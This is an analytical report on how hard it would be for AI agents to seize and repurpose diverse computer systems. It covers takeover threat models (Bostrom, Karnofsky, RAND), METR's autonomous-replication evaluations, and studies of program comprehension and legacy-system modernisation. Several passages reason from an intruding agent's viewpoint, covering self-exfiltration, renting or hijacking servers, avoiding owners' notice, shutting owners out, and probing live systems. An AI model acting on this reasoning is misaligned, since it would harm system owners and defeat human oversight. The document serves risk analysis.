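# How hard it would be for AI agents to take over and repurpose existing, diverse computer systems

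## What taking over and repurposing a computer system involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands and pursue a task over many steps. Some accounts of catastrophic AI risk include a stage in which such agents seize other people's computers and use them for the agents' own purposes, though this stage often gets no more than a line. How hard it would be depends on what "taking over" means and on which computers the plan needs. Some computers are new and nearly identical, while others are decades old and run software that nobody on the staff fully understands.

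### Agents, weights and harnesses

A trained language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The hardware is usually graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics that do many calculations in parallel. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their strongest models private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "open-weight" for models whose weights the public can download.

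A model by itself only produces output. The software that gives it tools, memory and instructions is the harness (called "scaffolding" in older writing). *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude, which is the model, and Claude Code, the program in which software developers use it, which is the harness. The harness sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions, and the model writes out the action it would take next. The harness carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to a record of the run, and sends the updated record back to the model. This loop repeats until the task is done or something stops the run.

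The harness makes a large difference to what a model can do. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a set of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That comparison did not hold computing effort equal, so the harness may not account for the whole difference. On a different benchmark, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness made for them and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. An AI that copied its weights to a new machine would also need a harness there to work as an agent, though a basic one can be a short program.

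### Three machines

The first example is a GPU server that a customer rents from a cloud company, which supplies computing over the internet on demand. The server probably runs the same standard operating system as thousands of others in the company's data centres, and it exists to run whatever the customer installs. Someone who has learned to use one of these servers can use most of the others.

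The second machine is a bank's mainframe, a large central computer that keeps accounts and processes payments. Its programs are written in COBOL, a business language from 1959. This is a legacy system, meaning an old system that its owner still depends on and finds hard to change. The difficulty comes from more than its age. *From Black Box to Blueprint*, an article on modernising such software, describes systems that "nobody wants to touch, but everyone depends on", with missing or long-outdated documentation and a shrinking group of experts to maintain them.

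The ageing software beneath global commerce has largely held up well, although layers of newer code have begun to strain it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The same article cites a 2022 estimate that replacing poor-quality software would cost $1.5 trillion. Cost isn't the only obstacle. Banks that keep their COBOL often do so because they fear losing knowledge they need, according to *Old code never dies* (2026), a practitioner's essay. For example, the rules for a forgotten type of account may exist only in the program that applies them.

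The third system is a controller in a water works, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps and valves. It is a kind of operational technology (OT), which NIST, the US standards institute, defines as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't stored on the computer. The program may switch on pump 3 when a reading passes a certain level, but a newcomer also has to know what pump 3 feeds and why the engineers chose that level.

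Heterogeneity means differences between systems in processor, operating system, language, configuration and purpose. The three machines differ in all these ways, but differences between machines of the same kind matter just as much. Two rented GPU servers may be practically interchangeable, while two banks that both run COBOL on similar mainframes may have programs that handle a late payment in almost entirely different ways, because each bank has spent decades adding its own exceptions. An intruder that had learned the first bank's system could reuse its knowledge of the hardware and language at the second, but would have to learn most of the second bank's rules separately.

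### Four senses of "taking over"

People use "taking over a computer" for at least four different achievements, and these make very different demands.

| Sense | What it means | What one has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access | Being able to run commands or change settings without the owner's consent | Some weakness in the machine or in how people use it |
| General use | Running one's own software on a machine while ignoring what the machine was for | The hardware and operating system, which are often standard |
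| Functional repurposing | Redirecting what a system already does, such as its payments or its pumps, to a new end | What the existing system does, and often why |
| Upkeep | Keeping a system working over time, including power, repairs, updates and fault handling | Enough to find and mend faults in whatever has to keep running |

Program comprehension means working out what existing software does and why, well enough to change it safely. An intruder may need to study one flaw closely to gain access, but does not need to understand how the bank calculates interest. General use also requires hardly any program comprehension. On the GPU server, general use gives the intruder everything worth having, which is computing power that can run a model. On the water-works controller, it is worth very little, because the device has far less memory than a large model needs.

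An intruder who wants to stay on somebody else's server has to avoid attracting attention, and the owner will probably investigate if their own work slows down or fails. So anyone who wants general use of the server for months needs to know something about what the owner expects to see.

Program comprehension matters most in functional repurposing, though how much is needed varies. A bank clerk can send a payment without having read a line of COBOL, and an agent with the clerk's permissions could do the same, within the same limits and checks. Changing the rules by which the mainframe handles all payments requires more understanding of the code, because the change has to do what the intruder intends and leave everything else as it was, or the bank's accounts will stop adding up. Software engineers use the term "behavioural equivalence" for the degree to which changed or rewritten software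 does the same as the original. It is hard to establish for a program that nobody has fully described.

Breaking a system is far easier than repurposing it. In January 2023, the database that the US aviation authority uses to send safety notices to pilots failed, and flights across the country couldn't leave. *Old code never dies* attributes the failure to a contractor who accidentally deleted files during maintenance. The contractor didn't need to understand the system to stop it, and a lack of understanding probably contributed to the failure. Similarly, someone who can shut down a waterworks may still be unable to run one.

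Upkeep is easy to overlook because the owner normally does it. The cloud company pays for the stolen server's electricity and replaces its failed parts as long as it suspects nothing. If the AI plans to shut the owners out or outlive them, it will have to do all of that work itself and deal with any faults in old programs that only a few retired engineers ever understood. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, treats taking control and operating without people as separate problems. His team concluded that an AI bent on human extinction would have to solve both, first gaining control of key physical systems and then keeping itself going without human support. Causing extinction is much harder than holding on to some servers, but the distinction is useful for lesser aims too.

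### Where the question came from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking among the "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the uses of hacking as "stealing hardware, money and infrastructure" and escaping human control. Stealing hardware is general use, while stealing infrastructure and keeping it working is functional repurposing plus upkeep. The list doesn't separate the two, and Bostrom's definition gives little reason to, because an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that good at hacking would, more or less by definition, find most systems easy to take over and repurpose. The definition doesn't show that greater intelligence would bring power on that scale,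 and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in the summary, criticised Bostrom for assuming that it would.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) brought the idea to a wider audience. The essay reports Bostrom's list, including the ability to "hack into human-built software across the world", but argues that the danger doesn't depend on such abilities, because AIs of roughly human ability would also pose it if there were enough of them. Karnofsky assumed that training the first such system would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year.

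In that scenario people have already given the AIs most of their computers, but the AIs lack somewhere safe from being switched off. Karnofsky suggests that human allies might rent servers for them, or that they might conceal what they were really doing on a company's own machines. He also considers a world in which human-level AI is kept scarce. A single AI there might hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit allies, earn money and acquire more server space. Nearly all of this is general use. The exception is a passing suggestion that AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment". As the aviation example showed, controlling equipment is much harder than disabling it. A later scenario from RAND does involve control, with an AI that controls the systems behind water and power supplies.

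The year after Karnofsky's essay, ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, gave part of the idea a testable form. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as the ability to do four things without human help:

- make money, whether by honest freelance work or by crime
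- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another

Three common terms describe parts of taking over and repurposing a computer system. Resource acquisition means an AI gaining computing power, money or access that it was not given. Self-replication means setting up a working copy of a model and its harness on another machine. Self-exfiltration means an AI copying its own weights out of its developer's control. The 2023 definition deliberately excludes self-exfiltration so that the threshold would still be useful if someone else had leaked or stolen the weights.

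Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave them twelve tasks, which they considered easier overall than ARA itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The team judged them "far from capable of ARA" but warned that the result could not rule out the ability in agents of the near future. The results are now a historical baseline, but current risk models still draw on their definition of ARA. That definition does not require an AI to understand anyone else's software, or even to break into anything, since an agent with money could rent its servers.

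### The disagreement

Some argue that old, varied and badly documented systems would slow an AI greatly. Edward Anderson, a professor of information management, warns in Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software* that AI coding tools, though fast, cause trouble when new code has to work with legacy systems full of old shortcuts. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, argues more broadly that the real world is too messy for hundreds of millions of AIs to be put to good use quickly. Others answer that an AI can ignore whatever it doesn't need to understand and will learn the rest quickly. One piece of evidence for this view is a report in the trade publication LeadDev that the software consultancy Thoughtworks now regards generative AI as a "practical default" for making sense of legacy code, including mainframes. Both Anderson's warning and Thoughtworks'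 experience concern people who work with the owner's permission and have colleagues to ask, so they are weak evidence about an intruder. To a fair extent the two sides are also discussing different things, since the first argument is strongest for functional repurposing and upkeep, and the second for general use. They still disagree about whether a takeover could succeed through general use alone and, if it couldn't, how long an AI would need to understand an unfamiliar system when a mistake might expose it.

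### What the evidence can show

No experiment can test the whole question, so any answer has to combine partial evidence. For program comprehension, studies of programmers working on unfamiliar software give a human baseline, and the records of banks and governments that modernised old systems show what it costs to change one without breaking it. Those costs don't transfer directly to an intruder. Owners have to preserve nearly everything the old system did, while an intruder might care about only a small part of it. But owners also have manuals, test machines and long-serving staff to help them. Tests of AI agents on old code then show how far the human baseline applies to AI, though every score reflects both the model and its harness.

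Evidence about access and general use comes from experiments and from the history of worms and botnets. Researchers test agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attack and defence, and in industrial laboratories with real controllers. They also test whether an agent can set up a copy of a model on a second machine. These experiments can show that an ability exists, but a test network may lack the clutter and alert defenders of a real one. Worms (programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine) and botnets (collections of hijacked machines under one operator) provide evidence from real networks, where they took over large numbers of other people's computers. However, they used much simpler software than an AI agent, and mostly took over computers without regard to what the computers were for.

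Incident reports cover AI agents on real systems, but only the cases that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Counts of the world's hardware give an upper limit on how many machines agents could put to general use, because however easily an agent gets into a machine, it can't run a capable model there without enough memory to hold the model.

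## Studies of how programmers come to understand unfamiliar software

Programmers often have to change software that somebody else wrote, and researchers have studied for decades how they learn enough to do it. An AI agent that wanted to repurpose a bank's mainframe, or keep one running without the bank, would face a similar problem. Studies of humans could understate the difficulty for an agent, since most of the programmers had colleagues to ask and an intruder would not, or overstate it, since the programmers were limited by human memory and patience.

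### Knowledge that isn't in the program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known argument that code alone is not enough to understand a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce their own understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are by-products. He called this understanding a "theory", borrowing the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom someone who has a theory can do a thing and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program, for example, can say which fact about real employees each part handles, why that part looks the way it does, and where a new rule would fit best.

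Naur relied on two cases. In the first, a group of programmers, A, wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. A gave B the annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Even so, several of B's main proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. They were patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Group A saw the problem instantly and suggested easy alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

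The second case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it for years, and they relied almost entirely on their memory and the annotated code. Other groups, who ran the system at particular sites, had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

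Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep doing useful work for years, and its death becomes obvious only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, a mainframe program that still runs reliably is dead once the last people who understood it have retired. An intruder with only the code would start from a worse position than group B.

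How much worse is open to dispute, partly because of Naur's own wording. He called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from its documentation alone, but also said that doing so was "at best costly" and liable to produce a theory that differs from the original. These statements are consistent only if the impossible part is recovering the *original* theory, and a different theory might serve an intruder perfectly well. Naur also accepted that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behaviour, and that the bad ones harm the program over the longer term. His neglected compiler was still in use and still changing a decade later.

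Naur's argument is therefore more of a problem for long-term maintenance than for a single act of repurposing. An intruder that wants to divert a bank's payments for a week has little reason to care whether its patch spoils the software's design, but the damage would matter to an AI that intends to run the software for twenty years. The evidence is also thin, since Naur had no measurements, only two stories from his own experience or from people close to the events.

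### Complexity that cleverness doesn't remove

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, drew a related distinction in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He separated accidental complexity, which comes from the tools and notation programmers happen to use, from essential complexity, which comes from the job the software has to do. On a bank's mainframe, the oddities of COBOL are mostly accidental, and a newcomer who reads COBOL fluently (as a language model may) gets past them quickly. The thousands of rules about accounts, fees and exceptions are essential, and even a newcomer fluent in COBOL still has to learn them.

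Brooks added that much of the essential complexity is arbitrary. Programmers cannot hope to find simple underlying laws, as physicists can, because software has to conform to institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. This matters for arguments that rest on an AI's superior intelligence. For example, if a bank promised special terms to the customers of a smaller bank it bought in 1987, an agent could not deduce the promise without finding some trace of it, in the code or elsewhere.

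Software tends to become harder to understand as it ages, according to the "laws of software evolution" that the computer scientist Meir Lehman developed from the 1970s onwards, at first from the history of OS/360. Lehman held that a program used in the real world has to keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory, and that it grows more complex as it changes unless somebody works to prevent that. He also held that the people around a system have to stay familiar with it, and that their understanding weakens if it grows too fast. He generalised these laws from a fairly small number of large systems, and later studies, especially of open-source software, have supported some of them better than others.

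Lehman's laws predict that a newcomer with only the code will find a long-used system harder to learn than a young one of similar purpose, because the older system contains more layers of past changes. They also predict that the newcomer's knowledge will go out of date. If an agent took over the system and shut its owners out, the tax rules and the neighbouring systems would keep changing, and the agent would have to change the program to match.

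### How programmers read code

Psychologists and software researchers have proposed several models of how people read unfamiliar programs. In the top-down model, which Ruven Brooks published in 1983, the reader uses knowledge of the program's subject to guess what it must contain, then looks for signs, called beacons, that confirm or refute the guess. Someone who knows banking expects an interest calculation somewhere and recognises it from a few names or a familiar formula, without reading every line. The model implies that a newcomer who knows the subject can learn the program quickly even without documentation, provided the beacons are present and not misleading.

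Nancy Pennington's work in 1987 supported a bottom-up model. The programmers she studied first worked out the order in which the program carries out its steps, and only then connected those steps to things in the world. On this account, a newcomer with only the code can learn much of what the program does, but needs outside knowledge to make those connections. In the 1990s Anneliese von Mayrhauser and Marie Vans combined the bottom-up and top-down models, finding that programmers who maintain large systems keep switching between them. A newcomer would then read from the top down where the program looks familiar, and slowly, line by line, where it doesn't. The idiosyncratic parts of an old system should therefore take far more time per line than the standard parts.

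*An Exploratory Study of How Developers Seek, Relate, and Collect Relevant Information* (Ko, Myers and colleagues, 2006) found in the laboratory that beacons can mislead. The researchers gave ten students with good Java experience a 503-line drawing program with no comments or documentation. The students had 70 minutes to fix three faults and add two features, while a computer interrupted them about every three minutes with arithmetic problems. They finished 3.4 of the five tasks on average, and one student finished all five.

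Most students began a task by searching the code for a word that seemed relevant. On average, 88% of a student's searches found nothing that the student later used in the task, and each student spent about 25 minutes inspecting irrelevant code. For a fault involving the colour yellow, half the students first opened the file PencilPaint, but the cause was in a file with a much vaguer name, PaintWindow. The students needed only a small part of the program; for one of the new features, they treated an average of 33 lines as relevant, or about 7%.

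That last figure is good news for an intruder, who also needs only part of a system, but the searches show that finding the right part can be most of the work. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large legacy system, because the program was tiny and the participants were students. Some of the wasted time also came from scrolling and losing track of browser-style tabs, which would trouble an AI agent much less.

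### Where working time goes

*Measuring Program Comprehension* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest field measurement. The researchers installed recording software on the computers of professional developers at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks, and analysed 3,148 working hours from 78 people on seven projects. The software logged mouse and keyboard events and sorted the time into four categories. Comprehension took 57.6% of the time, more than ten times as much as editing, which took 5.0%. Navigation (moving around code and web pages) took 24.0%, and everything else took 13.4%.

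Developers with under three years in the profession spent 66% of their time on comprehension, compared with 44% for those with more than five years. Xia and colleagues also examined 200 sessions in which someone had spent over twenty minutes trying to understand something. Missing or inadequate comments contributed to 46% of these sessions, missing or unclear documents to 40%, and meaningless names to 38%. Two senior developers who had led work on legacy systems said their teams spent more than 90% of their time on comprehension, because they had to read the code before anyone could write the missing documents. That figure is based on two people's recollection, but legacy systems are the kind most relevant to this report.

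The 58% is an estimate, because the software could not detect thinking directly and instead counted pauses of between one second and five minutes as comprehension. With a minimum pause of half a second the figure was 61%, and with a second and a half it was 53%. Two developers each checked four hours of their own recordings and agreed very closely with the software's results, though they were judging their own past thoughts. The article also gives exactly the same pair of averages, 63.22% and 53.54%, for Java against C# projects and for maintenance against new development, so at least one of those comparisons is probably a misprint.

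A more important problem is that the comprehension figure mixes public knowledge with private knowledge about one company's program, and only the need for private knowledge protects that program from a well-read outsider. Nearly half of the comprehension took place in web browsers, where developers most often searched for solutions to technical problems. A developer who looks up how to connect a Java program to a database is learning something that thousands of other people know and that a language model probably learned in training.

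*Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) reports a different result from Microsoft, based on surveys of 104 and 176 software engineers and interviews with eleven. When the engineers estimated their own time, no single activity dominated, and understanding existing code was one of several with similar medians. People estimate their time badly, but the percentages are also shares of different totals. In the study in China, the median developer had only 37.4 recorded hours over ten working days, because the software left out meetings and long absences. Comprehension would have been a little over a quarter of an 80-hour fortnight.

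In the Microsoft surveys, 66% of engineers called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, the highest share for any of the nineteen problems listed. Understanding someone else's code was a serious problem for 56%, and understanding how a change would affect code elsewhere was one for 55%. To find out why code was written the way it was, engineers looked first at the code itself. Of the time they spent on this, 42% went to reading the code and 20% to running it in a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a program and examine its state.

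If that failed, they went and asked a colleague. They mostly avoided the design documents, which were hard to find and often out of date. Most teams had an unofficial historian, often the lead developer, who knew the answers. One interviewee remarked that "lots of design information is kept in peoples' heads". Engineers rarely wrote down what they had gone to great trouble to learn, so the next person had to start again. An intruder who had read every document the company owned would still lack much of what its staff know. Fewer than a fifth of the people invited responded, and Microsoft in 2006 may not be representative of a bank in 2026, but the pattern fits Naur's cases well.

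### Newcomers and reverse engineers

Newcomers take a long time to become useful, as we would expect if so much knowledge is in people's heads. Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus measured this in 2010 from project records. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a new developer completed each month levelled off within a few months, while in a large project it took up to a year. When they adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity kept rising throughout the three years measured. New developers also moved gradually towards work that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system. Developers can therefore seem fluent by monthly task count well before they would be trusted with the central parts.

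*Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, a study of records from eight large product groups at Microsoft, found that new staff often take weeks or months to make a major contribution or match their colleagues' productivity. Some of that time goes to learning the company's procedures, meeting people and sometimes learning the trade itself. New staff also get help. LaToza and colleagues found that teams assign newcomers a mentor, choose low-risk faults for them to fix first, and review their early changes with extra care. An intruder would get none of this help, but would not have to fit into a team.

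Reverse engineers are a closer match for an AI agent taking over an unfamiliar system. They work out what a program does from its machine-readable form, usually to find security flaws or analyse malicious software. They typically have no human-readable source code or internal documents and cannot ask the people who wrote the program. Some programs are also deliberately made hard to analyse. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) asked sixteen reverse engineers to pick a program they had recently worked on and repeat the process on screen while answering questions.

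The reverse engineers worked in three phases. They first got a rough overview of the program, then used that overview to choose a few parts worth examining, and then tested specific guesses, often by running the program. The results led them to other parts, and they repeated the last two phases until they had what they wanted. Experience helped them throughout, particularly in deciding what to ignore.

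The sixteen reverse engineers studied by Votipka and colleagues demonstrated programs that had originally taken them between several hours and several weeks to analyze. Their work shows that people can build a working theory of a program without its authors, contrary to the strongest reading of Naur. But reverse engineers usually have a narrow question, such as whether a program contains a certain flaw. They do not have to add a feature and then maintain the program for years. The participants also chose their own examples, and may have preferred ones that went well. With so few participants and no standard task, Votipka and colleagues could describe the process but not measure how often it succeeds.

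Controlled studies of reverse engineering give some idea of how quickly people can understand unfamiliar code. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about a fragment of under 150 lines that software had partly translated back into readable code. At that rate, a system the size of Naur's second example would take around 870 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. This estimate is rough, because a good reverse engineer would skip most of the lines but would also have to trace connections between distant parts of the system. A larger study, *RE-mind* (2022), recorded 39 novices and 33 experts examining two unfamiliar programs picked by the researchers, for a total of 16,325 minutes, or nearly four hours per person.

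A general weakness of this research is that it extrapolates from fragments of code to whole systems. Levy and Feitelson, in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, point out that most academic studies use short pieces of code, and argue from interviews with experienced developers that understanding a system is a distinct activity. The measures are doubtful even for short pieces. *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) reports that the length of a piece of code correlates so strongly with earlier measures of comprehension that it may explain some of their results. No study described here timed how long a capable programmer takes to learn an unfamiliar large legacy system from the code alone and then change it safely, which is the measurement needed to answer this report's question.

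### If comprehension were ten times faster

Suppose a job takes a developer 100 hours, of which 58 go on comprehension, the share Xia and colleagues reported. If an AI made comprehension ten times faster and changed nothing else, those 58 hours would shrink to 5.8 and the whole job would take 47.8 hours, about 2.1 times faster than before. Even if comprehension took no time, the other 42 hours would remain, and the job would be only about 2.4 times faster.

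By Amdahl's law, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Fred Brooks used the same reasoning to argue that removing all accidental complexity cannot make programmers ten times as productive unless it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the effort.

The answer depends heavily on what one counts as comprehension.

| Part that becomes ten times faster | Share of time | Speed-up of the whole job | Limit if that part took no time |
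|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, average in Xia and colleagues | 58% | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Comprehension and navigation together | 82% | 3.8 times | 5.4 times |
| Comprehension of legacy systems, using the two developers' estimate | 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

The bottom row is the most relevant to an old mainframe but has the weakest evidence. It also suggests that faster comprehension would matter most on the systems that people find hardest to understand.

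None of these is a forecast for an AI agent, because an agent would probably navigate and edit faster as well. If every step became ten times faster, so would the whole job. But the calculation shows that any steps that don't speed up soon account for most of the time. An agent in someone else's system might have to wait for a long test to finish, or for the end of the month, when a rarely used part of the accounts program runs. Xia and colleagues did not measure such waits separately, so their data don't show how much time the waits would take.

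### From people to AI agents

Some of the difficulty in these studies comes from human limits rather than from the software. The students in the drawing-program experiment spent 35% of their time on the mechanics of navigating the files, often to find something they had already seen. (Xia and colleagues later miscited this figure as time spent on understanding.) A language model can read all 503 lines of that program at once. The largest project in the Chinese study had 11 million lines, which is more than a model can take in at one time. A model would have to search and take notes as people do, but it would still read each part much faster.

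The findings about programmers' motivation also don't apply well to AI agents. Naur thought that fitting a new theory to an old program was so frustrating that a team would usually do better to start again. Engineers at Microsoft didn't write down what they had worked hard to learn, because checking in a comment was a nuisance or because they didn't want to look like the expert. An agent can write down everything it learns if its harness provides somewhere to keep the notes, and other copies of the agent can read them. A company has to train each new employee separately, but a group of agents might need to learn a given system only once, though they would still have to learn the next bank's system.

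Naur would have objected that notes cannot hold a theory. He argued that changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. That was a reasonable ground in 1985 for thinking that only a human could have the theory, but it is much weaker now that machine-learning systems recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written down the criteria. A model that has learned from many programs may well recognise the similarities Naur meant, and tests of AI agents on old code are better evidence of whether it does than his argument is.

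This reply does not answer the rest of Naur's argument. If the only person who knew the reason for a rule has retired without recording it, even a faster or cleverer reader will not find it in the code. The best available substitute is to experiment, as reverse engineers do. An agent with a copy of the payments program could feed it thousands of invented payments and record what happens to each. Without any documents, it might discover that the program waives a fee on accounts opened before a certain date.

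The agent could not learn from the experiment whether the waiver is a legal obligation, a forgotten promotion or a mistake that another program corrects. An intruder that only wants the program to keep behaving as before can copy the rule without knowing the reason for it. The reason matters when the agent wants to change something nearby, or when circumstances change and somebody has to decide whether the rule should still apply.

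Experiments also need somewhere safe to run. Without the owner's test machines, an intruder may have only the live system, where a test payment would move real money and a wrong guess may alert the accounts department. Even with a complete copy of the software, the agent would lack the other systems that send the software data and the clerks who know which of its warnings to ignore. An agent can learn the common cases by watching ordinary traffic for weeks without touching anything, but rare cases, such as a leap year or the failure of another bank, may not come up in that time.

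## What owners' attempts to modernise old systems show

The software is probably part of the reason some organisations struggle to modernise their own old systems, even with staff and access that an intruder would lack. But many of their delays come from budgets and committees.

### The condition of old systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For its report *Information Technology* (2025), the GAO asked 24 agencies which three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on attributes such as age, supplier support and running cost, and picked the 11 with the worst scores. These are 23 to 60 years old. Eight use outdated programming languages, and four rely on hardware or software that no longer has support. The two problems often occur separately. For example, both of the Treasury's systems run on COBOL and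 assembly language, which fewer and fewer people know, but their hardware and operating systems still have support.

Replacing such systems takes a long time. GAO had published a similar list of ten in June 2019, and by February 2025 the agencies had modernised three of them. They expected to finish four more in the next few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last one. Four of the systems on the 2019 list are also on the 2025 list, including one at the Department of Defense that is 60 years old and still has no modernisation plan. GAO was looking for the worst cases, so these systems are weak evidence about the average one.

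British officials have trouble counting their legacy systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) draws on more than 500 leaders in 120 public organisations. It estimates that about 28% of central government's systems are legacy, but individual organisations ranged from 10% to 60%, and around 15% of respondents could not give an estimate. According to the summary, the share rose from 26% in 2023, but the main text gives 26% as the growth in the number of legacy systems, so the trend is unclear. No complete register of these systems exists, so an intruder who obtained every inventory the government holds would still not have a full list of what it runs.

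The same review gives examples of how systems vary within a single government. NHS England uses around 50 different platforms for managing contact with the people it serves. The environment department runs four digital services for trade in food and farm products. They do nearly the same thing, but are separate because the policies behind them differ slightly. Someone who had learned one would know most of what the others do, but would still have to find the differences.

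The difficulty of replacing old systems is only one reason owners keep them. For *How Do Professionals Perceive Legacy Systems and Software Modernization?* (2014), Ravi Khadka and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and checked the answers with a survey of 198 people. The practitioners valued their legacy systems highly because the business depended on them and years of use had shown that they worked. The obstacles to replacing them were organisational and commercial as well as technical. An old system's survival is therefore weak evidence that nobody could change it, since often nobody has had a good enough reason to try.

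### Figures that people repeat

The best-known statistic about COBOL is that the world still runs about 220 billion lines of it. People usually credit a 2017 Reuters graphic, but the number is close to the 200 billion that the research firm Gartner was already giving in the 1990s, and neither came with a count that anyone could repeat. In 2022 Micro Focus published an estimate of 775 to 850 billion lines, up to nearly four times as many. This estimate can be traced to a survey from which the company extrapolated, but Micro Focus sold COBOL tools and had an obvious interest in a large number. Even an exact count would not show how hard the code is to repurpose, because it would include a great deal of repetition.

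Another common claim is that as much as 70% of the software in Fortune 500 companies is at least twenty years old. Insurance Journal traces the figure to a report by McKinsey, a consultancy that sells a tool for modernising old software.

The claim that US agencies spend about 80% of their IT budgets on operations and maintenance has a better source, because GAO takes it from what the agencies themselves report. However, it covers all existing systems, including new ones, so it doesn't measure the cost of legacy systems alone. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI*, a 2025 factsheet from a non-profit that does research for the US government, gives almost the same share. Citing a 2022 think-tank report, it adds that this is double the private sector's share, which would put private companies at around 40%. The British review's figures are much higher, at 67–70% in heavily regulated private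 industries and close to 60% among the digital leaders, compared with 70–85% in some large public bodies. The two countries may define upkeep differently, but the claim that agencies spend double the private sector's share looks doubtful.

If the British figures are roughly right, most of the money goes on upkeep even in well-run organisations with modern systems. An AI that shut the owners out would take on that work whether the systems were old or new. But legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern alternatives, according to the British review, which uses the tax authority's COBOL contracts as its example.

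### TSB's migration weekend

TSB is a British retail bank that had about 5.2 million customers in 2018. It split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's computer systems. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), it had the option to stay on that stable platform until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Proteo, the system Sabadell used for its own banks. A Sabadell subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate the new version. The original deadline for the move was November 2017, which TSB later admitted had been "based on very little information".

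TSB first moved services such as cash machines and card payments, then moved most of its customer services, internal systems and customer data over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. After that it could not realistically go back to Lloyds's platform.

The data arrived safely, but the services that customers used to reach their accounts did not work properly. In its reply to the independent review of the project, TSB (2019) said that every customer account had transferred "to the penny". On the Monday, however, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), and 59% of payments attempted through internet banking failed. Customers phoned instead, but faulty settings had left the bank with about a quarter of its intended line capacity. Those who got through to the automated system waited around 90 minutes,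 and 70% of them gave up.

One cause was that some settings differed between two data centres that TSB had specified as identical. TSB meant to run both at once so that either could cover for the other, and had planned to test them together under heavy load. In the weeks before the move, it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one, because the other was already serving live customers and a test might have disrupted them. The IT staff saw this as a technical matter and did not raise it with the board. The Financial Conduct Authority thought that testing both would probably have exposed the fault.

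TSB was unlikely to discover it from paperwork either. It never required SABIS to produce design documents for the new infrastructure. It agreed to accept configuration documents instead, which could not show whether SABIS had built what it had designed, and in February 2018 it stopped insisting on a full set. The board had encouraging evidence, including nine successful rehearsals and earlier moves, and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, but none of it reproduced what happened when the whole customer base arrived.

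TSB commissioned the independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May. Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report* reports that the reviewers first asked for the record of known defects in September 2018 and ten weeks later received what they were told was the complete set. They counted 4,424 defects still open when the system went live. TSB counted 4,396 in its own analysis but said only 98 of them were related to the migration. The reviewers said TSB had reached that figure by leaving out whole categories of defects. More than a year after the system went live, the bank and the reviewers still disagreed about how many relevant defects it had contained.

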